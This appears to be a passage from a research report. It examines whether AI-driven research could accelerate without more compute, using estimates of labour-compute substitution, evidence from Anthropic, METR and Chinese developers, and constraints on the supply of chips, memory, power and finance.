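When σ is below 1, compute eventually becomes a bottleneck, but that point can be far off. With σ at 0.8, research could become several times as fast as it is today before compute limited it much.

Self-sustaining acceleration is harder to get. Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions for it, assuming AI can do everything a human researcher does. The conditions depend on σ and on r, which compares the returns to research effort with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If σ is above 1, r only has to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has half the weight, r has to be above 2. If σ is below 1, the acceleration sustains itself only if ideas get *easier* to find as methods improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

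Some models of an intelligence explosion leave out the limits that a fixed stock of chips might impose. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, examines when AI labour can replace human labour, but explicitly sets aside possible limits from training and experiment compute. A favourable result from such a model therefore doesn't show that AI research can speed up without more chips.

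### Two opposite estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, such a company will use 2^σ times as much compute per employee, which is 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5 and four times if σ is 2.

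Two ways of measuring research compute gave opposite answers. Measuring it in FLOP gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute of 2.58, which means labour easily replaces compute. Measuring it as the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

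The results differ because the largest training runs grew faster than the price of a FLOP fell. If a FLOP costs half as much as before but the largest run needs five times as many, a full-size experiment costs 2.5 times as much. Companies bought far more compute, measured in FLOPs, as it got cheaper, which is how they would behave if it could replace staff. But when compute is measured in full-size experiments, its price rose and companies kept spending more on it, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

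Better methods don't remove the limit in the experiment version. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result does so for both the tests and the final model, so the company can still run only as many full-size tests per final run as before. Better extrapolation would help. If researchers could predict a method's value from runs a thousandth of the full size, they could do a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test uses. Whitfill and Wu assume this skill stays constant, but AI systems doing research might be better at it than people.

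The evidence for both estimates is weak. They rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also doubtful, because Denain and Wu later estimated that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024.

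The higher estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that determines whether compute becomes a bottleneck. However, the margin of error around 0.89 includes 1.

### Methods that need large runs

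A fixed stock of chips would also stop the largest training runs from growing much, which matters if the gains from the best methods depend on scale. Forethought uses Gundlach and colleagues' study to estimate the size of this effect. Between 2017 and 2025, pretraining methods became 21,400 times as efficient when the actual growth in training runs is included, but only 155 times as efficient at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Without that growth, efficiency takes about 13 months to double instead of about 7.

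Even the 155-fold gain came mostly from replacing LSTMs with transformers. Without another invention of that size, progress at a constant scale would be much slower than 13 months per doubling.

Some evidence points the other way. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. These gains came on a small and shrinking training run, and they don't include the switch to transformers, because GPT-2 already was one. But this is a single target that many people have tried to reach quickly, and they could borrow ideas from much larger projects.

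Forethought also points out that scale-dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each larger scale makes new methods possible, a company that stopped adding chips after a large expansion might have many such methods left to discover.

Scale-dependence also means that past estimates of r may be too high, because larger training runs inflate the efficiency growth used to calculate them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this but argues that the error is probably small. In his hypothetical example, a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026.

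| | Usual calculation | Corrected calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used with the 2026 methods | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Compute the 2025 methods would need to match the result | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Efficiency gain | 3.3 | 2.5 |

In the corrected version, the company tests its new methods at the old scale, so the larger run doesn't inflate their measured gains. Davidson guesses that companies compare their methods every few months. Training runs grow little in that time, so the bias should be much smaller than in a comparison over eight years.

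A small correction can still matter. Growth rates depend on logarithms, and log 2.5 is about a quarter less than log 3.3, so with Davidson's numbers an apparent r of 1.2 would fall to about 0.9. The loop would slow down instead of speeding up. These numbers are illustrative, and Davidson wants companies to publish the real ones.

The correction is also incomplete because it removes the benefit of using the 2026 methods in a larger run but doesn't account for the growth in the company's budget for experiments while it was finding those methods.

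### What happened at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on what happens when research labour grows much faster than compute. METR attributed most of the company's roughly twofold speed-up to AI, and none of it to faster growth in training compute. According to Bot Mutiny, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they let it use their models for free. METR depends on these companies for access, and has said that criticising redactions could put future access at risk.

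Anthropic seems to consider a large speed-up plausible. Cotra quotes its securities filing, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the speed-up must plausibly come from AI rather than from faster growth in compute. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

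The substitution formula gives a rough idea of what this speed-up implies about σ. Cotra estimates that AI has to make methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast to produce it. If compute has half the weight and σ is 0.5, research output can't reach the middle of that range, however much labour AI adds. If staff are right that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, output would be 2.9 times as high with a σ of 0.8 and 3.5 times as high with a σ of 1. The evidence is far too rough to tell these two values apart, even though output has a ceiling only at the lower one. This fits Davidson's view that Anthropic's record counts against only the most extreme version of the bottleneck.

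METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The finding also concerns a company that planned to keep adding chips.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the loop could sustain itself without more chips or people. They found that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared, though this figure has risen recently. Over 15 points, roughly a year of progress at the frontier, gains of 15% a point would make research about 8 times as productive, while gains of 9% would make it less than 4 times as productive.

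They published this in September, before METR's assessment. The new figures don't obviously change the answer. dprkay puts the recent trend in Anthropic's version of the index at 29 points a year. If the whole 12-fold gain that staff report came during one such year, each point would correspond to a gain of about 9%. Some of the gain surely came earlier, which would lower that figure, but an average can also hide a steep rise in the last few months. The two indexes may also use slightly different scales.

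### Was it reinforcement learning?

All of this assumes that AI labour caused the speed-up, which nostalgebraist doubts. Anthropic may instead have been getting the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. The growth rate of scores has doubled only once at each company. If coding agents had given the whole field a second boost, one might expect the best scores to be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Nobody credited agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents weren't good enough at the time.

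METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as the cause. A company could move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning and improve its models faster because it was using the chips better, even if its total compute grew no faster than before. METR had data on both kinds of training, so it was well placed to notice such a shift, but the public can't see what it found.

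METR already accepts part of this explanation. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, and its guess of 80% for AI's share covers only the current speed-up. Both accounts could be right if reinforcement learning started the faster trend and AI researchers kept it going. METR also said that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training fully on its own. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with a 12-fold gain in productivity, although people working closely with AI could still get a lot more done.

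Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, finds the AI explanation unsurprising, partly because Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold six weeks earlier. He notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when the Mythos family appeared, but that the internal models METR included don't fit that pattern. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks there was only a jump, but it doesn't answer nostalgebraist, who agrees that the trend became steeper and disputes the reason.

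### Developers short of chips

Chinese AI companies offer a rough natural experiment, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

That is a short lag for companies with far less compute. If two companies have equally good methods and both increase their training compute five-fold a year, the one with a tenth as much will be about 17 months behind. Chinese developers must therefore have had more than a tenth of the frontier's training compute, used it better, or got help from elsewhere.

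DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of using chips more efficiently. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or slightly worse. DeepSeek's model took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's took 30.8 million, or 11 times as many. Estimating training compute from parameters and tokens gives about the same ratio. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 3.6 × 10²⁵ for Llama.

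Sanderson and colleagues investigated whether progress could continue under such restrictions by sorting methods into those that need large amounts of compute and those that help at any scale. The first group includes transformers, mixture-of-experts designs and sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others. The researchers estimate that transformers were 20 to 50 times as compute-efficient as the best earlier translation models. The second group includes layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking too much, and FlashAttention, which reduces memory traffic.

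They then tested several methods on two sizes of a small language model. The methods that should work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and performed about as well as the old methods in the larger one. These results fit their classification, but tests at two small sizes can't show how large the gains become at the frontier.

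Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls can slow progress but can't stop all of it. DeepSeek is a less encouraging example for research on a fixed stock of chips than it first appears, because one of its main savings in computation came from a mixture-of-experts design, which they classify as needing large runs. DeepSeek could use this design because it still had enough chips for a run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

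A bigger problem with the comparison is that Chinese companies' stock of chips wasn't fixed, although they were short of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia designed to comply with the first American rules and could sell to China until late 2023. Companies can also rent chips in other countries, and smugglers have brought restricted ones into China. Outsiders don't know how much compute these routes provide. A steady lag may only mean that compute was growing at about the same rate in both countries.

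Chinese developers also learn from their American rivals by reading their research and can train on their models' answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Learning from rivals saves a follower many experiments, because someone else has already found out what works. If every developer had a fixed stock of chips, there would be nobody with more compute to copy.

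DeepSeek's chief executive said money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had a business interest in saying so, but a company that could easily replace chips with researchers would have had less reason to complain about the bans.

### A test that would decide it

Companies could narrow the disagreement by publishing figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the growth rate of efficiency inside each company, how research spending is split among people, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Experiment compute matters most here, because METR's public conclusion covers only training compute.

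These figures would still describe companies that were adding chips, so only an experiment could show what happens when the stock is fixed. Whitfill and Wu hope to run randomised trials to measure σ. A company could randomly assign each of several dozen research problems to a team with either the usual AI labour or ten times as much, and either the usual experiment compute or ten times as much. After a few months, it would measure how much compute each team's methods saved. If compute and labour have equal weight, ten times the labour on the usual compute should produce 1.8 times the progress if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times if σ is 2. Results from the teams with extra compute and the usual labour would show whether the weights are equal.

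Such a trial could measure σ, but it couldn't show whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come faster. To test that, the company would have to give one group a fixed set of chips for a year or more and let it divide them as it liked between AI researchers and experiments. After each improvement, the group would replace its AI researchers with the better model. The company would time each doubling of efficiency, always at the original training scale, as Davidson proposes. If the doublings kept getting shorter, AI research could accelerate without more chips, at least for a while. If they got longer, the feedback would be too weak to sustain acceleration.

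The group would also have to work without results that the rest of the company, or its competitors, had found with more compute. This condition would be the hardest to meet, because the models doing the research would have learned from those results before the test.

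## Can the supply of compute keep growing?

Leading AI developers are all still adding chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly six-fold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the success of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

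### What the trend would cost

With a dollar buying about 1.49 times as much computing power each year, spending on chips has to grow about 1.7-fold a year to keep the trend going. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. If chips keep the same share of that money, spending in 2030 would have to reach

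$777 billion × 1.68⁴ ≈ $6.2 trillion,

or about 5% of today's world economic output. The analysts whose forecasts Vanguard collects expect nothing like this. Their consensus is about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and hardly any growth from then until 2030.

Compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat. Suppose the world's computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so that 60 of its current 100 units were bought in the past year. Next year the same money buys 1.49 times as much, or about 89 units. If nobody scraps old chips, the total grows 1.9-fold that year, 1.7-fold the year after and 1.6-fold in the third year. Flat spending would therefore slow growth gradually, and Whitfill and colleagues expect a slowdown of this kind to delay AI's progress by years.

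### How much compute is left to take

The largest developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they take a bigger share of it. Suppose a developer has 10% of the world's compute. Its compute grows five-fold a year, as the compute used in frontier training runs has since 2020, while the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year. The developer's share then doubles every year and reaches 100% after log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 years.

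The table replaces the 10% with estimates of actual shares at the end of 2025. It divides Epoch AI's median figure for each developer by a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Customers had bought about 20 million by then, but the lower total allows three months for new chips to go into service. The last column assumes that each developer's compute grows four-fold a year and the world's three-fold, roughly as OpenAI's and the world's did in 2025.

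| Developers | Share of world compute | Years to reach 100% if the share doubles yearly | Years to reach 100% at 2025's growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical developer | 10% | 3.3 | 8.0 |
| OpenAI | 11% | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 18% | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| Those two, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI | 38% | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The estimates for individual developers are rough. DeepMind could have anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

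No group of developers will get all of the world's AI compute, since companies also need AI chips for social media feeds, open models, robotics and other uses. If the five largest developers could get 80%, they would reach that limit in mid-2028 at 2025's growth rates. From then on, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that four-fold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

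The two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, are already competing hard for existing compute. Anthropic agreed this year to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

### Lithography machines and wafers

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. It had capacity for about 65 machines of the standard type this year (ASML, 2026). In July it planned to add 30% for 2027 and was considering another 30% for 2028, which would bring the total to about 110. By October, it was warning that demand would exceed its planned capacity in both years and was looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply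 in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers are eager to secure orders for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

A 30% annual increase can't be compared directly with 2.5-fold growth in compute, because new machines add to the ones chipmakers already have, each generation of chips provides more computing power per wafer, and chipmakers can shift wafers from other products to AI chips.

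The easiest way to make more AI chips has been to use manufacturing capacity that would otherwise serve other customers. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's leading-edge wafers, and the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12% of the supply in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest went into phones, computers and networking equipment. When AI designers needed more, they could outbid the makers of these products instead of waiting for a new factory.

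AI's share of leading-edge wafers can't keep growing for long. If AI's use of these wafers grew 1.7-fold a year, the same rate as spending, and total supply stayed the same, it would take the world's entire supply by about 2029. The real limit is further off because TSMC is adding capacity, though phone makers won't give up all their chips. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process.

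Substantially expanding an existing chip factory takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for ASML to deliver the machines. Building a new leading-edge factory takes four or five years. Chipmakers are reluctant to start such projects without some assurance that demand will last, which their customers have begun to provide through long-term agreements. In April, ASML reported that demand for chips was outpacing supply and that chipmakers, supported by these agreements, were speeding up their expansion plans.

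### Packaging and memory

Advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC does nearly all of it for the leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could package around 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 37,500 at the end of 2024 and 70,000 at the end of 2025. This nearly five-fold increase in two years shows that a manufacturer can sometimes relieve a shortage quickly.

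The packaging shortage hasn't completely ended, since the International Energy Agency (IEA) still listed packaging among the things limiting data centres in November 2026. But at least one large buyer has found a lot more capacity. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI. Each one needed both packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

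HBM became the main bottleneck in 2025, and its supply has been harder to expand. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in large quantities, and in May all three had effectively sold out. American chip designers got a one-off boost in supply when new export controls closed the Chinese market. Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, just before the rules took effect. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were buying nearly all the HBM in the world.

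Dan Kim, chief strategy officer of the research firm TechInsights, said at a seminar that some people expected the memory shortage to last a few more quarters, but his firm expected it to last much longer (박, 2026, *AI가 바꾼 공식…"메모리 공급난, 몇 분기로 안 끝난다"*, a Korean news article). Building a new memory factory takes over three years. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also needs far more wafers than ordinary memory (DRAM) for the same amount of storage, so a manufacturer that switches a production line to HBM loses more ordinary memory than it gains in HBM.

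The shortage has therefore spread to phones, computers and ordinary servers. CSIS, an American think tank, judges in *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* that SK Hynix's planned factories are unlikely to bring relief before late 2027. In November, *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams, 2026) described American companies considering buying ordinary memory from China. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT is expanding quickly, and TechInsights expects most of CXMT's new capacity to go into ordinary memory for now. That could still help AI developers indirectly, because competition in ordinary memory gives Samsung and SK Hynix a reason to use more of their production lines for HBM.

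Some buyers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV machines they need. The two Korean companies also plan to spend 800 trillion won on four memory factories in the south-west of the country. The government aims to prepare the industrial site within five years, so these factories may add little supply before the 2030s.

### Electricity

In its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, the IEA projects that data centres of all kinds will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase, or an extra 44 gigawatts of continuous demand.

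The IEA expects slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging to hold growth back. Developers have proposed far more data-centre capacity in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland than the local grids can now support, and they won't build all of it.

Compute growth will fall considerably below its recent rate unless the IEA's projection is too low. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for about 1.74 million H100-equivalents. At the same ratio, the world's 16 million H100-equivalents would need about 17 gigawatts. Adding the projected 44 gigawatts by 2030 would increase power for AI about 1.3-fold a year. If each watt also supports 40% more computing power every year, as at the record sites, compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year. Starting from 10 gigawatts instead of 17 would raise that only to about 2-fold.

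Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* is more optimistic about the next year. It expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and notes that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's power generation and 2.5% of China's, which both grids could manage. It is also about half of France's generation and 90% of Britain's, so the largest sites will probably remain concentrated in a few countries.

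Electricity is also cheap compared with the chips that use it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity can cost up to $50 billion, according to The Information. At $80 a megawatt-hour, the electricity to run it for a year costs about $700 million. If the $50 billion is spread over five years, doubling the price of power raises the site's annual cost by only about 7%. A developer can therefore afford power sources that a household or a steelworks couldn't, such as its own gas turbines, which xAI used at Colossus while it waited for a larger grid connection.

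Developers also look for companies that already have power. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, which are building sites for Anthropic to use, all started as Bitcoin miners and had large electricity supplies before the AI boom. Working with several such companies lets a developer build in different places at once instead of waiting for one large connection.

These are good reasons to think that power won't stop the build-out in 2027, but they are less convincing for 2030. If compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40% a year, AI's need for power grows about 1.8-fold a year and reaches roughly 300 gigawatts by the end of the decade, about half as much as the United States generates now. Willingness to pay doesn't help much if there aren't enough turbines and transformers to buy, and a large power plant takes two to three years to build even by Epoch AI's fairly optimistic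 estimate.

### Construction and lead times

A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, though individual sites range from 1 to 3.6 years. Epoch AI measures this from the first visible clearing of land to the date when the whole site can draw a gigawatt, using satellite images, permits and company statements. The dates are approximate because an image or permit may appear months after the work it shows. Developers usually open a site one building at a time, so the first chips are running long before the site is complete.

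In 2025, Epoch AI argued that lead times like this one would slow the growth of compute. A developer that needs a few hundred chips can rent them within days, but the larger the project, the slower the parts of the supply chain it depends on.

| What the developer needs | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Less than $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
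| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre and a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major expansion of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

In Epoch AI's account, lead time grows by about a year for each tenfold increase in investment. This wouldn't slow growth if investors committed all the money at the start. But nobody knows how much a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so Epoch AI expected investors to proceed in steps of about tenfold and wait to see whether each one paid off, which takes longer as projects get bigger. OpenAI's stock of compute was then worth over $15 billion and growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

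Epoch AI acknowledged that its estimate could be too high. xAI built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have the money. Better evidence about what AI is worth could also let investors commit before a system is in use.

So far investors have been less patient than the argument assumed. OpenAI's planned spending on compute tripled in 2026 instead of growing 2.2-fold, and before construction had begun, lenders put up about $15 billion for data centres that Anthropic will use. This doesn't refute the argument, because the longest delays come with the largest investments. Memory makers already wait more than three years for new factories, and the memory shortage is the most persistent in the supply chain.

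### Whether the money will run out first

From 2023 to early 2026, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year, while the cash their businesses generated grew 23% a year, according to Epoch AI. On those trends, their combined spending would overtake their cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point and Amazon was reaching it. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta later that year and Microsoft in 2028. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amazon had $1.2 billion left after capital spending in the year to March, down from about $26 billion a year earlier.

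All five companies are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life. But they can no longer keep increasing their spending with their own cash alone. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder, and others have turned to bonds and leases.

AI developers have much less cash of their own. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines how Anthropic dealt with this. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Lenders have since provided or committed nearly that much.

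The larger part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for this purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the chips. Broadcom has promised to cover most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt, because it earns money when Google's chips sell. In a similar arrangement, Google supports part of the $15.2 billion borrowed to build five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment.

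Lenders accept lower interest in return for these promises. The largest group of lenders with Broadcom's support gets 5.75%, while lenders without it get 8.5%, a difference of $660 million a year on the first group's $24 billion. Broadcom's support explains only part of this difference, because the supported lenders are also repaid first.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on compute in the near term. Its most persuasive evidence is the $4.5 billion lent without support, because those lenders took a direct risk on Anthropic at a high but affordable interest rate. Anthropic's annualised revenue had also passed $47 billion by May 2026, which should make the next loan easier to get. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028. That would cost a trillion dollars at Huang's upper estimate.

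One borrower's success doesn't show that the market will provide so much. These deals also move risk to a few large suppliers, and one of them, Google's parent company, is about to spend more than its business brings in. If several AI developers had trouble paying at once, their guarantors would have to cover the payments when lenders were least willing to lend.

The Information takes the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that data centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a cost of nearly $7 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, smaller cloud companies that depend heavily on borrowing. Finance may well limit these companies before it limits Google or Microsoft.

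The two positions also concern different dates. In 2026 chipmakers couldn't supply everything that buyers had the money for, but no recent loan is good evidence that anybody could pay $6.2 trillion a year by 2030.

### Could companies build too much?

Memory shortages have often ended in gluts, because high prices lead all the manufacturers to build factories at the same time, and the new factories open together years later. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, and conditions didn't return to normal until 2024.

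A modest forecasting error is enough to cause overcapacity. Suppose manufacturers expect demand to grow 60% a year and start factories that take three years to build. If demand grows 30% a year instead, after three years it will be 2.2 times today's level while capacity will be 4.1 times, leaving nearly half the capacity idle.

Investors were already worrying about a memory glut in July, when Wang (2026) reported in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* that a rally in memory shares had stalled. Castellano (2026) warns in *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* that the danger may come only when the new factories open. Bryant (2026) argues in *Micron's massive profits are a guarantee of trouble* that the industry's record profits are themselves a warning sign.

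Kim thinks this time may be different because AI companies have started to make money from their services, so their demand for memory won't disappear easily. Long-term contracts also give manufacturers some protection, but only if customers can pay. IDC (2026), a market research firm, notes that the main producers have deliberately put profits ahead of volume, and expects shortages of some kinds of memory to last beyond 2027. But producers have the strongest reason to expand when prices are highest.

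The same question applies to data centres. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned revenue at an annual rate of a little over $70 billion, less than a tenth of what the hyperscalers are spending this year. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because data centres last for years and serve many other customers. Still, the spending makes sense only if AI revenue keeps growing very quickly.

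There is little sign of overbuilding so far. The hourly price of GPU time had risen about 30% by May, and AI companies have had to ration their services. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* describes how they limit use of monthly subscriptions and send simple questions to smaller models.

A glut would at first help the supply of compute. Memory makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, so halving its price would cut that cost by a third. Chips already in data centres would also keep running, perhaps at lower rents. Later, though, manufacturers would cancel factories and lenders would become cautious, leaving too little capacity when demand recovered.

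### How earlier forecasts have done

Forecasts of spending have been much too low. In January 2026, analysts expected the largest technology companies to spend about $485 billion on AI infrastructure that year, but by July they expected $730 billion. The current forecast that spending will stop growing after 2027 comes from the same kind of analysts, so it deserves some scepticism.

Forecasts of construction have erred in both directions. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana in late 2029 or 2030, but it now expects the site to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the capacity of today's largest site. In May, SpaceXAI was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and by November the site had an estimated 1.5 million.

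Other sites may be running late. When Epoch AI introduced its data centre tracker in late 2025, it listed four sites, including Colossus 2, that would reach a gigawatt between February and July 2026. In November 2026 it still described the largest sites as "approaching" a gigawatt. This is weak evidence of delay, because some of Epoch AI's figures cover the whole site and others only its computing equipment.

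The most ambitious forecast came from Epoch AI, which estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 210 times the published estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute. If training compute grew five-fold a year, developers would reach that scale in early 2030, but at 2.5-fold growth they would not reach it until late 2032.

The largest known training runs have recently fallen behind the faster rate. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Five-fold growth a year would have produced a run nearly ten times as large by December 2026, but the highest published estimate is less than twice as large. Developers keep most of their training compute secret, so there may be larger runs that outsiders don't know about. A shortage of chips is an unlikely explanation, since Colossus 2 could do GPT-6 Astra's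 training in three weeks. Developers may have found better uses for their chips, such as running experiments and serving paying customers.

### Where a slowdown would appear first

Some measures would show a slowdown long before the supply of compute was affected, because each part of the chain has its own delay.

| Indicator | Sign of a slowdown | Approximate warning |
|---|---|---|
| ASML's orders and planned output | No further expansion for 2028 | 2 years or more |
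| Construction starts, from satellite images | Fewer new gigawatt sites | About 2 years |
| Hyperscalers' spending plans | Growth well below 70% a year | 6 months to a year |
| Interest on debt without a guarantor | Rates well above 8.5%, or no lenders | Several months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | Growth below 2.5-fold a year | Weeks to months |

The warning times are rough estimates based on the lead times above. ASML's decision about 2028 is worth watching closely, because extra machines ordered later would arrive too late to produce many chips before 2030. Quarterly sales are the most direct measure but also the noisiest, since they dip whenever buyers wait for a new generation of chips.

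If GPU sales slowed, rental prices would help explain why. Rising prices would mean customers still wanted more compute than manufacturers and power companies could provide. Falling prices would mean demand had weakened or companies had built too much.

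## Do larger biological models work better?

Even if the supply of compute grows more slowly from now on, biologists could train their models with hundreds of times as much compute as they use today. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on what they want to predict. Models have become steadily better at inferring the shapes of proteins as they have grown larger. But the largest models are often no better than medium-sized ones at predicting how a mutation affects a protein.

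### How the models learn

Protein and genome models learn from sequences much as language models learn from text. Some learn by filling in gaps. The ESM-2 protein models, for example, were trained on sequences with 15% of the amino acids hidden, and they gave a probability to each of the 20 possibilities at every hidden position. Others, including Evo 2, predict each letter of a sequence from the ones before it, so they can also generate new sequences.

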